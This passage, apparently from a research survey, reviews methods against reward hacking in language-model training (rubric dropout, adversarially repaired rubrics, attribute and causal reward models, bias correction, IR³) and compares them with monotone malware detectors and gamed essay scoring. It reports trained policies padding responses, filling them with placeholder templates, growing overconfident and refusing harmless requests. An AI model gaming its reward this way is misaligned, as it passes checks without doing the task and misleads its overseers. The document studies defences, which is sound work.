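A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. Many criteria are also generic, such as "well organised", so a template that satisfies one can earn reward on thousands of questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each step to make such shortcuts less reliable. It scores all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly.

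On average, dropping criteria at random does not change which responses training favours, but it makes some advantages less consistent. Suppose two responses each score 10 points above their group's average. One gains all 10 points from a single criterion, and the other gains 1 point from each of ten criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both responses keep 5 of those points on average. But the first keeps either 10 or 0, a standard deviation of 5, while the second has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The model should therefore learn broad improvements more steadily than narrow ones. The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

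They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the trained models' responses to separate benchmark questions. The table shows the grades Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Highest score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
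| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Late in training, every science response reached the maximum length, and most of the text was repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout reduced the decline in the science score but did not prevent it. The score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Smaller models showed smaller or less consistent gains from dropout, and dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none.

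Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement, dropping each with 50% probability removes that requirement only one time in eight. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and keeping or dropping each group as a whole, which further improved the stronger model's scores in both subjects and at every model size. A method that gave more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the responses ended with lower scores than the full rubric, possibly because it concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to game.

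Stopping training early might do as well as dropout. On the medical questions, the full-rubric run peaked at 31.2, above the dropout run's later average of 30.1. A developer would need a reliable signal of when to stop, such as occasional grading by a stronger model or the likelihood measure that Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

### Attacking a rubric before using it

Another approach is to look for loopholes before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models write, attack and repair a rubric. The attacking model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and a separate judge confirms that the response has a serious defect. A repairing model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

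One rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the response named Paris, so a response that also placed Paris in Asia earned full marks. In another case, a criterion required a definition of convergence without specifying what a correct one should contain, so a wrong definition passed. The repaired rubrics caught both errors.

The researchers measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, this accuracy rose from 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt to 77.1% after attack and repair. The best competing method reached 74.0%. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria barely changed (4.4 before and 4.7 after), so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad response.

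Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier showed that greater accuracy does not guarantee resistance to gaming. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also trained three small policies with the rubrics, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. Its advantage remained when the benchmarks corrected for length and formatting, two common targets of gaming. This is indirect evidence about gaming, because the researchers did not track whether the rubric reward and true quality diverged during training.

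The choice of model to write a rubric can affect accuracy more than repairing the rubric does. On one set of test questions, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of rubrics from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 62.1% to 73.6%, but rubrics that DeepSeek-v4-Flash wrote in one attempt scored 83.5%. A repair process can fix only the defects that its models detect. None of these rubrics came from human experts, so the experiment tests written structure more than expert knowledge.

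### How much depends on the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues' results roughly show how much of the harm from training came from the judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, training lowered overall quality by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale under the weak judge and by 0.95 points under the strong judge, according to panel models that did not see the rubric. In science, the loss fell from 1.65 to 0.31. The rubrics in each subject were the same for both judges, so the better judge removed more than half of the loss in both subjects. Much of the remaining loss probably came from the rubrics, since even a perfect judge cannot deduct points for a fault that no criterion mentions.

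The experiments on mathematics also suggest that the judge matters most when written rules are hard to apply. Almost any verifier was good enough for simple numerical answers, and rules were also cheap and hard to fool, but for complex answers the choice of verifier determined whether training helped at all. Grading open-ended questions with rubrics is more like checking complex answers, because deciding whether an explanation is adequate requires more understanding than comparing two numbers. However, cost discourages developers from using stronger judges. The stronger model in the dropout experiments cost 20 times as much per word as the training judge, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks.

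These studies do not show how much a rubric helps compared with no rubric, because every policy in their main comparisons trained on some kind of rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues changed the judge; Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bias to the judge; and the other two teams changed the rubric. To measure the effect of having a rubric, researchers would have to train one policy with a judge that applies a rubric and another with the same judge giving a single overall score, then compare both on a measure that neither was trained to optimise.

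A designer can at least inspect a written rubric before training, as they could a short formula. If they find that 90% of the weight rewards adding content, they can predict that responses will grow longer, and they can reweight the criteria.

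## Reward models built from named attributes or corrected for known biases

Designers can build named qualities into the reward model instead of giving a judge a rubric, so that the model calculates its score from ratings for helpfulness, correctness and so on. Alternatively, they can keep an ordinary reward model and remove one flaw that an expert has named, such as a tendency to score long answers too highly. In both cases the expert supplies little more than the names of the qualities or the flaw, and the rest comes from data.

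### Scores that pass through named attributes

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, give a reward model the kind of concept bottleneck that Delfosse and colleagues gave their Atari agents. The score is

- w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₀c₁₀

where each c is a predicted rating of the response on one concept, such as truthfulness, safety or readability, and the weights w depend on the prompt. GPT-4o provided the concept labels by choosing which of two responses did better on each concept.

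Labels are expensive, so the paper mainly studies which ones to collect. Choosing the labels expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most made the concept ratings accurate faster than choosing at random. But the model predicted the preferred response about equally well whichever labels it had, possibly because the researchers trained the concept ratings on preferences as well as on concept labels. A rating called "honesty" can then contain information about preferences that has little to do with honesty.

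ArmoRM is a larger model of the same kind. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, froze an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters and added a linear layer that turns its internal features into 19 ratings. Most of the ratings correlated strongly with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each one, choosing the multiple that brought the correlation to zero on a reference dataset. A small network then weights the ratings according to the prompt, so safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and very little for a mathematics problem.

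The weights are never negative, so ArmoRM's score is monotone in its adjusted ratings. But the ratings are learned predictions, and a policy can raise a helpfulness rating without being more helpful. For any one prompt, the weights are fixed and each rating is a weighted sum of the same internal features, so the final score is also a weighted sum of those features, as in an ordinary reward model. The named attributes limit which weighted sums are possible, but they don't stop a policy from writing text that produces misleading features.

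On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.6, and one with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM was also trained on additional data, so the named attributes may not be the only reason it scored well.

Neither paper trained a policy against its reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies against ArmoRM in *IR³*, but only to test whether they could reconstruct a reward from a policy's behaviour. They did not report whether those policies gamed ArmoRM.

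### Attribute ratings under optimisation

The closest test comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained one model on ordinary preferences and another to predict attribute ratings, then averaged their scores to get the reward. Like Gao and colleagues, they measured true quality with a gold model. The prompts came from a different source than the reward models' training data, which makes the test harder.

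Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose steadily with the combined reward, and the combination beat two earlier methods for preventing gaming. Under best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405, the combination did worse than the ordinary reward model alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute model, which was weak because detailed ratings are scarce. Averaging also lets a policy offset a loss on one attribute with a gain on another, so it can still raise its reward by exploiting an error in any single rating.

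Training both kinds of score on shared internal features beat all the alternatives under both kinds of optimisation. With this training, the ordinary preference score alone worked about as well as its average with the attribute ratings. The ratings had apparently helped by shaping what the model learned, and the final score did not need to pass through them. That makes them a useful inductive bias, but it is poor evidence for the bottleneck itself. The policy was also small (2 billion parameters), and n = 405 is far below the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues reached.

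### How two reward models respond to single concepts

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) examines the internal activity of ArmoRM and of Skywork, an ordinary reward model of the same size that gives a single score. For each of six concepts, the software uses the difference in the model's internal activity between contrasting texts as the concept's direction. It then adds multiples of that direction to the model's internal state and records how much the reward changes.

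Adding one unit of "agreement" raised Skywork's reward by 1.002 and ArmoRM's by 0.0034. Most of this difference comes from ArmoRM's much smaller reward scale. The table therefore gives each effect as a percentage of the typical difference in reward between the better and worse answers in each of Nadaf's helpfulness pairs (6.4 for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM). Alignment is the cosine between the concept's direction and the direction that raises the reward, so scale does not affect it.

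| Concept | Skywork, alignment | ArmoRM, alignment | Skywork, effect | ArmoRM, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.34 | 0.07 | 16% | 4% |
| Verbosity | 0.32 | −0.05 | 14% | −4% |
| Helpfulness | 0.29 | 0.08 | 13% | 10% |
| Formality | 0.29 | 0.05 | 13% | 5% |
| Confidence | 0.26 | 0.06 | 12% | 8% |
| Hedging | 0.25 | 0.08 | 11% | 8% |

On this scale, ArmoRM still responds less than Skywork to every concept. It responds most to helpfulness, while Skywork responds most to agreement. This is roughly what the designers of an attribute-based model would hope for.

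These results call for caution for several reasons. Nadaf represents ArmoRM by the average of its 19 objectives, but the model weights them differently for each prompt, so the averaging alone could weaken the alignments. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet each raises the reward from both models, so the directions probably capture something besides the concepts they are named after. A separate test with pairs of texts also gave different results. Skywork strongly penalised sycophancy, despite its response to "agreement", and ArmoRM rewarded confidence and formatting while Skywork penalised both. However, that test used only two pairs for each of these biases.

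None of this measures gaming, because a policy changes the words of a response rather than the reward model's internal state, and it can combine many small effects that a test of single concepts would miss. Nadaf proposes, as future work, removing a concept from a reward model and checking whether a policy trained on the edited model behaves differently.

### Subtracting a known bias

Suppose an expert decides that length should not affect the reward. The simplest correction fits a linear regression of the reward on a set of named features, using a fixed test set, and subtracts the part due to length:

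- corrected reward = reward − g × length

where g is the regression coefficient on length. On the same test set, the corrected reward has a coefficient of exactly zero on length, and its coefficients on the other features do not change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use this projection as the standard example of correcting a single bias, and argue that it can lead a policy to exploit a different one.

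A simple case shows how. Suppose the reward is 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence, with both features scaled to have a variance of 1. Suppose also that they are normally distributed in the starting policy's responses and have a correlation of −0.6, because longer answers contain more hedging. Training with a KL penalty of strength β then shifts each feature's average by its own coefficient, plus the correlation times the other coefficient, all divided by β:

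| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3)/β = 0.32/β | (0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5)/β = 0 |
| Length removed | (0 − 0.6 × 0.3)/β = −0.18/β | 0.3/β |

Under the original reward, the pressure towards longer answers happened to cancel the pressure towards more confident ones. The correction removed the reward for length as intended, but nothing then offset the reward for confidence, so the policy became more confident.

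### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO against a newer and stronger version of Skywork. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in the response, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran four random seeds for each value.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
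| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model states | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice score showed no problem. On open-ended questions, the model trained with the strongest penalty was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Its stated confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused these problems. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when a user pushed back, did not change significantly.

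The researchers' explanation is that reward models tend to favour confident answers, and a length penalty discourages the hedging that would otherwise limit confidence. This is plausible, but it is better established that accuracy fell than that the pressure shifted to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The team did not measure whether the trained policy's reward depended more on confidence than before.

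The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The penalty was fixed rather than estimated from the reward model's bias towards length, so it may have been too strong.

Another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite found a similar result when it retested a length penalty on three other models. Quality still declined late in training, this time with overcautious refusals as the remaining form of gaming. But the study showed these refusals only through examples and did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

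### Why a fixed test set cannot tell success from substitution

Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by what happens to the policy after training, compared with a policy trained on the uncorrected reward:

| True reward | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
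| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The designer may have subtracted too much, in which case subtracting a fraction of that amount would help. Or the feature may have carried real information about quality, in which case subtracting even a fraction would not help. A correction can also move from one class to another when the designer estimates it on different data, such as judgements by language models instead of people.

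Their main theorem is that no score on a fixed test set can separate successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection in every case. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every response. An extension of the earlier example shows why. Suppose responses have a third feature, quality, which is the true reward. Removing the 0.5 reward for length changes the policy's averages by

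- change in quality = −0.5 × (covariance of length and quality)/β
- change in confidence = −0.5 × (covariance of length and confidence)/β

Both covariances depend on the starting policy's responses, not on the test set. The correction raises quality if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. It leaves confidence unchanged only if confidence is unrelated to length. The same reward model and correction can therefore produce four different outcomes from four starting policies. Every test-set score would still be identical, because none of them depends on the starting policy. The published proof constructs four starting policies in a setting of this kind.

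The theorem shows that such cases exist but not how common they are, and test scores can still be informative. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues review, reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies did after reinforcement learning.

A second theorem shows that researchers can identify the outcome by training a policy or selecting responses with both the original and the corrected reward, then measuring the change in true reward and in every other spurious feature. In practice, they have to estimate the true reward, and an expert has to list the features. Lamparth and colleagues accept that researchers can then claim only that a correction caused no substitution among the features they measured. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two different starting policies.

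### A correction that passes its own test

The same team retested a published calibration method that estimates the average reward at each response length and subtracts it. They generated 64 responses to each prompt and used five reward models to pick the best, with and without the correction. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-n sampling only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the reward models, the within-prompt correlation changed from positive to negative, meaning that shorter answers tended to score higher.

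With two of the reward models, the responses chosen after correction lost slightly more often than they won against those chosen without it, and with two others they won slightly more often. The largest drop was in mathematics, where accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Removing a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal state worked better. This correction weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the choices of four. Some members of the team that tested the method had also developed it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

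### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the team's own retests. Twelve others reported that true reward rose after optimisation but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13, including ArmoRM, did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward after optimisation. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's responses.

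This does not mean that the methods failed. Lamparth and colleagues proposed this strict standard themselves, after most of the work had appeared. A designer might reasonably accept a small rise in confidence in exchange for a large rise in quality. The 12 works with improvements are evidence that removing a named bias can help.

Those improvements do not always carry over to new settings. ODIN, one of the 12, trains separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score before optimisation. In its developers' tests, the resulting policies did better than ordinary ones at the same response length. Two later teams rebuilt ODIN and found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, although one team's training run may have failed. Zhang and colleagues found that the gold score fell during reinforcement learning with ODIN on unfamiliar prompts, and concluded that correcting for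 length alone is not enough.

### Causal reward models

Causal reward models are designed to ignore a spurious feature altogether, as the pruned rewards did in Tien's robot tasks. Ideally, for example, changing only the length of a response would not change its reward. Training for this directly would require pairs of responses that differ only in length. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that these are hard to write, because nobody can easily cut a response from length 100 to 50 without changing anything else. Its method instead penalises any statistical dependence between the spurious feature and the model's representation of the response.

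Independence is necessary for this ideal but does not guarantee it. Suppose a reward model gives higher rewards to long answers on half of all prompts and to short answers on the other half. If both lengths are equally common for every prompt, a long answer is as likely to get a high reward as a short one, so reward and length are independent. But changing the length of any answer would still change its reward, so a policy could learn which prompts have higher rewards for long answers and pad its answers to those prompts.

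According to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, one version of the method reduced the targeted bias and improved accuracy on film and business reviews after reinforcement learning. Another version lowered accuracy on the film reviews by up to 21 percentage points, possibly because a run failed. Neither result includes measurements of untargeted features.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents CausalRM, which splits a response's representation into a causal part and a non-causal part. On mathematical reasoning, its average reward hardly varied with response length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. It was also less sensitive to sycophancy than strong alternatives. These results describe the reward model's scores on existing responses, and by Lamparth and colleagues' theorem, such evidence cannot rule out substitution.

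Some related methods have stronger evidence. CROME uses a language model to identify which attributes make an answer good, then uses those attributes to generate extra training pairs for the reward model. According to the survey, policies trained with CROME won 59.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval after an adjustment for length, against 52.4% with the ordinary reward model. The CROME paper also reports that responses became slightly shorter and that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points when the reward model picked the best of several responses. These measurements are closer to what the second theorem requires, but they leave out confidence and sycophancy.

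### Finding the flaw after training

The methods described so far require an expert to name the flaw before training. Beigi and colleagues' system, IR³, starts from a policy that has already learned to game its reward. A network learns to pick out this policy's response from a set that also contains four responses from the original model. The score it uses to choose serves as a reconstruction of the reward the policy learned in training.

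A sparse autoencoder then breaks the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the reconstructed reward. The system flags a feature if its average contribution on known examples of gaming is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. Retraining then rewards the remaining features and, in the version below, penalises the flagged ones. The expert supplies about 100 to 500 examples of gaming, and a language model names the features afterwards.

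| Measure | Trained on the proxy | Length penalty | IR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 3.52 | 3.85 | 4.38 |
| Proxy score minus true score | 1.86 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |

Beigi and colleagues took these measurements after optimisation, which makes them more convincing than CausalRM's results. The true score rose, and the policy refused harmless requests less often without answering harmful ones more often. Its general abilities stayed within 3% of the original model's.

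Apart from those checks, each measure concerns the flaw that the system was trying to remove. The main comparison does not track sycophancy or confidence. Confidence is a particular concern because 5 of the 22 features that IR³ flagged for excessive length represented unnecessary caveats, and 7 of the 19 that it flagged for excessive caution represented deference and hedging. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that losing this kind of language made their policy overconfident, and their multiple-choice test did not detect the problem. An IR³ repair should therefore include a comparison of the policy's accuracy and stated confidence on open questions before and after.

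## Scoring systems that people try to game

IR³ can remove a flaw only after someone supplies examples of gaming. Developers of malware detectors and essay-scoring software have had such examples for more than twenty years, because people try to fool both. Malware authors, who want low scores, and exam candidates, who want high ones, both benefit from learning what affects the score.

Evading a malware detector is similar to training a policy against a proxy. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes evasion as a search problem in which the attacker starts with a malicious file and keeps changing it until the detector accepts it. Some attack programs check the detector's score after each change and keep only the changes that lower it, which is a simple form of optimisation.

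The main difference between a malware author and a policy in training is that the malware author has to keep the malware working, whereas nothing forces the policy to preserve any part of its earlier behaviour. Attackers also stop once they cross the detector's threshold, while training keeps pushing the score up. Altered malware is still malware, so researchers can count the detector's errors without judging the quality of anything.

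### How harmless content hides malware

Many malware detectors inspect a program without running it. They list its features, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it imports, and add up their weights. Suppose a detector flags any program that scores above 1, and a malicious program has three suspicious features worth 1 point each. If its author adds five harmless features worth −0.5 each, its score falls from 3 to 0.5 and the program passes with all three suspicious features intact.

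Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, show that standard neural networks share this weakness when they take such lists as input, because their first layer also adds up a contribution from each feature. They trace the trick to spammers who padded messages with words common in legitimate email. A later attack on a PDF malware detector inserted content into malicious files, which cut their scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

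A monotone detector prevents this, because adding a feature can never lower its score. In the example, this would mean forbidding negative weights. The harmless features could then raise the score or leave it unchanged, but they could not cancel the suspicious ones.

### What the guarantee requires

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, built a detector on this principle. If it flags a program, it will also flag every version that an attacker can make by adding features. This holds however many features the attacker adds, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the detector. The guarantee has three conditions:

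- Every change available to the attacker leaves each feature the same or raises it.
- The detector's score never falls when a feature rises.
- The detector flags the original program.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* that the first two conditions are enough to keep a flagged program flagged. Conversely, they prove that any detector that withstands a given set of changes is equivalent to a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. However, the proof builds those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it does not help anyone find them in advance.

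Meeting the first condition takes expert knowledge. Incer and colleagues went through the 13 categories of features in an earlier detector, considered what an attacker could easily change, and kept eight. They kept imported functions because an attacker can easily import functions that the malware never uses but can't easily remove one that it needs. They dropped the internet addresses a program contacts because an attacker can easily switch to others.

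The researchers redefined some features. A digital signature from a trusted company suggests that a program is harmless, and attackers can remove a signature much more easily than they can obtain one. The researchers therefore recorded the absence of each company's signature, a feature that attackers can raise but not easily lower. The earlier detector also had a separate feature for each packer, a tool that hides a program's contents. Switching packers would have lowered one feature and raised another, so they merged the packer features into one that records whether a program uses any packer.

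Experts can misjudge what attackers are able to do. Microsoft reports that malware authors have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates. Incer and colleagues made this kind of attack harder by accepting only signatures from well-known signers with no record of signing malware, but their guarantee would fail against an attacker who obtained one of those signatures.

Gimenez and colleagues tested what happens when the first condition does not hold. They used a standard set of several thousand features, including some proportions, which fall when an attacker adds other content. A monotone network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of malware samples, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. When the researchers instead used 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower, both networks withstood every attack, so the choice of features provided the protection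 in these tests. The monotone constraint added a proof of robustness, but it made the network much worse at telling malware from harmless programs. The monotone network scored 69.0% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, while the ordinary network scored 89.9%.

An automatic method kept only the standard features that none of 1,033 attack examples lowered. A random forest using those features withstood every attack and scored 95.2%, slightly better on both counts than one using the 40 that an expert chose. The method needs examples of attacks, though, and it may keep a feature that a new kind of attack can lower.

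### The cost of an early monotone detector

Incer and colleagues tested their detector on a collection of 1.1 million programs. In the tests closest to real use, they trained it on earlier data and tested it on later data. It caught 61.9% of malware on average, with false alarms on 1.0% of harmless programs. An ordinary detector caught 74.6%, with false alarms on 0.9%. The researchers call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The ordinary detector also had twice as many features, so the difference reflects both the constraint and the discarded features.

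Running both detectors and flagging any program that either one flagged recovered most of the loss. The combination caught 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector accounted for 56 percentage points of this, and no permitted change could hide those programs. Only the ordinary detector caught the programs in the other 17 points, so an attacker might still hide them.

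Microsoft adopted the same arrangement in its Defender antivirus software in late 2018. Its monotone models detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones. But the company says that, on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one monotone model blocks malware that nothing else catches.

### MalSets

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, checks Android apps. It reduces the cost of monotonicity but does not remove it. It works in four steps:

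1. A general-purpose text model converts the name of each feature into a list of numbers. The detector can therefore use features that it never saw in training, which made up 85% of the distinct features in the test period.
2. A small neural network converts each list into 200 values, none of them negative.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value that any feature produced.
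4. It adds up these 200 maximums, using weights that cannot be negative.

If one suspicious permission produces a value of 0.9 in some position, adding a thousand harmless features with values of 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.9. Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, and the last step is constrained so that the weighted sum cannot fall when the maximums rise. No other step needs a constraint, so the network in the second step can learn from the data without restriction.

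The researchers used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, dated 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the first year, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. They also ran five kinds of attack, each of which could insert as many as 100 pieces of harmless code into a malicious app. The table compares MalSets with DeepDrebin, an earlier neural network. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The last column gives results against an attacker who knows the whole model.

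| Detector | F1 without attacks | Detected malware that the strongest attack hid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, last layer monotone | 17.5 | 100% |
| DeepDrebin, every layer monotone | 13.1 | 0% |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 96.5% |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% |

The constraint still lowers MalSets's F1 by a fifth. MalSets scores slightly higher than DeepDrebin because the rest of its design is better, and far higher than a monotone detector of the type Incer and colleagues proposed, which scored 23.9 on the same data. Constraining only DeepDrebin's last layer was the worst choice. It halved the score and gave no protection, because harmless features could still cancel suspicious ones in the earlier layers.

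Whether the constraint is worth its drawbacks depends on how many attackers use this trick. In another test, the strongest attack altered every malicious app, and the altered apps entered the monthly updates. The unconstrained version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets' F1 stayed at 38.4.

The drawback arises because a monotone detector cannot lower a program's score for any feature it contains. If a harmless app contains every feature of a malicious one, it must score at least as high. This problem affected 32% of malware when the detector could read only 10,000 selected features, but only 3% when it could read them all. Tien and colleagues stopped their robot arm from spinning by removing inputs, whereas here extra inputs reduced the constraint's drawback. The extra inputs were safe because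 the constraint limited how an attacker could use them.

The zeros in the table follow from the proof, so they are not independent evidence of security. The proof covers only malware that MalSets already detects. It does not apply to attackers who remove or disguise suspicious features, or who tamper with the training data.

### Proving other properties

Developers can also prove that some attacks that delete content will fail. Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a network to detect malicious PDF files even after a limited number of insertions and deletions in their structure. They proved that, on average across three such limits, 92.27% of the malicious test files would still be detected after any permitted combination of changes. The network's accuracy on unaltered files was 99.74%. Attackers who ignored the limits could still succeed, but one automated attack needed up to 21 times as many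 changes as it did against other detectors. When the researchers adapted the attack to their own defence, it needed only 3.7 times as many.

That proof covers particular files, but attackers can produce files unlike any in a test set. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) therefore sought guarantees for every possible input. Their method trains a classifier, then uses an exact solver to look for a pair of inputs that breaks a chosen rule. If the solver finds one, the method adds a constraint and retrains the classifier, repeating the process until no such pair exists.

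The rules came from expert knowledge about what attackers can afford. For a classifier of spam accounts on Twitter, the researchers studied 6,125 advertisements for accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. They therefore required that gaining followers never make an account look more suspicious to the classifier. A spammer who wants to use follower count to look less suspicious then has to pay for more followers. Other rules limited the effect of features that cost almost nothing to change, such as the number of tweets. If the classifier was at least 98% confident that an account was spam, changing any one of these features could not change that classification.

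Enforcing five kinds of rule at once reduced the share of spam accounts caught from 87.0% to 81.6% and raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 2.4%. An existing method that enforced only monotonicity caught 86.7%, with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The new method caught 83.2% when it enforced monotonicity alone, so some of the loss came from the training procedure rather than the extra rules. Training typically took 29 hours, compared with a minute for an ordinary classifier. The rules make gaming more expensive but still possible, and an expert would have to revise them if the price of followers collapsed.

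### Essay scores built from expert features

Automated essay scoring relies on expert knowledge even more heavily. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the Graduate Record Examination (GRE) for graduate school applicants, has used its e-rater software since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small set of "intuitive" features, covering qualities such as grammar, organisation, development and vocabulary. The scoring model can rest entirely on expert judgement, but usually a linear regression weights the features to match the scores that human readers gave to past essays.

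ETS looked for weaknesses in e-rater early on. In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), experts in writing and language technology wrote essays that they thought e-rater would score too high or too low. They found it easier to get scores that were too high, which they could do by repeating the same paragraphs. Later versions of e-rater flag such essays, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014).

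*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes the best-known test. Perelman and three students wrote a program in four weeks that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical but meaningless essays full of long, rare words. He submitted 38 of them to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. None scored below 4 on the six-point scale, and 16 received the top score. All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit of 1,000. Three other scoring engines also gave the program's essays high scores.

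Perelman is a committed critic of automated scoring, and he designed the program around e-rater's published features. The test therefore doesn't sample what students write, but a deliberate attack is the right way to find out whether people can game a score.

### Signs of good writing without the writing

The experts had sensible reasons for choosing these features. Good writers tend to know more words, and in a timed exam they tend to write more. But e-rater measured vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and organisation and development by the number of parts in an essay and their average length. None of these measurements requires the essay to mean anything. Perelman compares them to a room lined with books, which suggests a well-read owner even though an interior decorator may have bought the books by the foot.

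In Miller and colleagues' terms for strategic classification, the features were mostly symptoms of good writing, and candidates could produce those symptoms more easily than they could learn to write well. The human scores used to fit the model could not reveal this, because candidates who were trying to write well rarely used long words without making sense.

The trick has much less effect when used sparingly. *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) describes an experiment in which Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer and rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the scores did not change. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and that candidates could replace many more.

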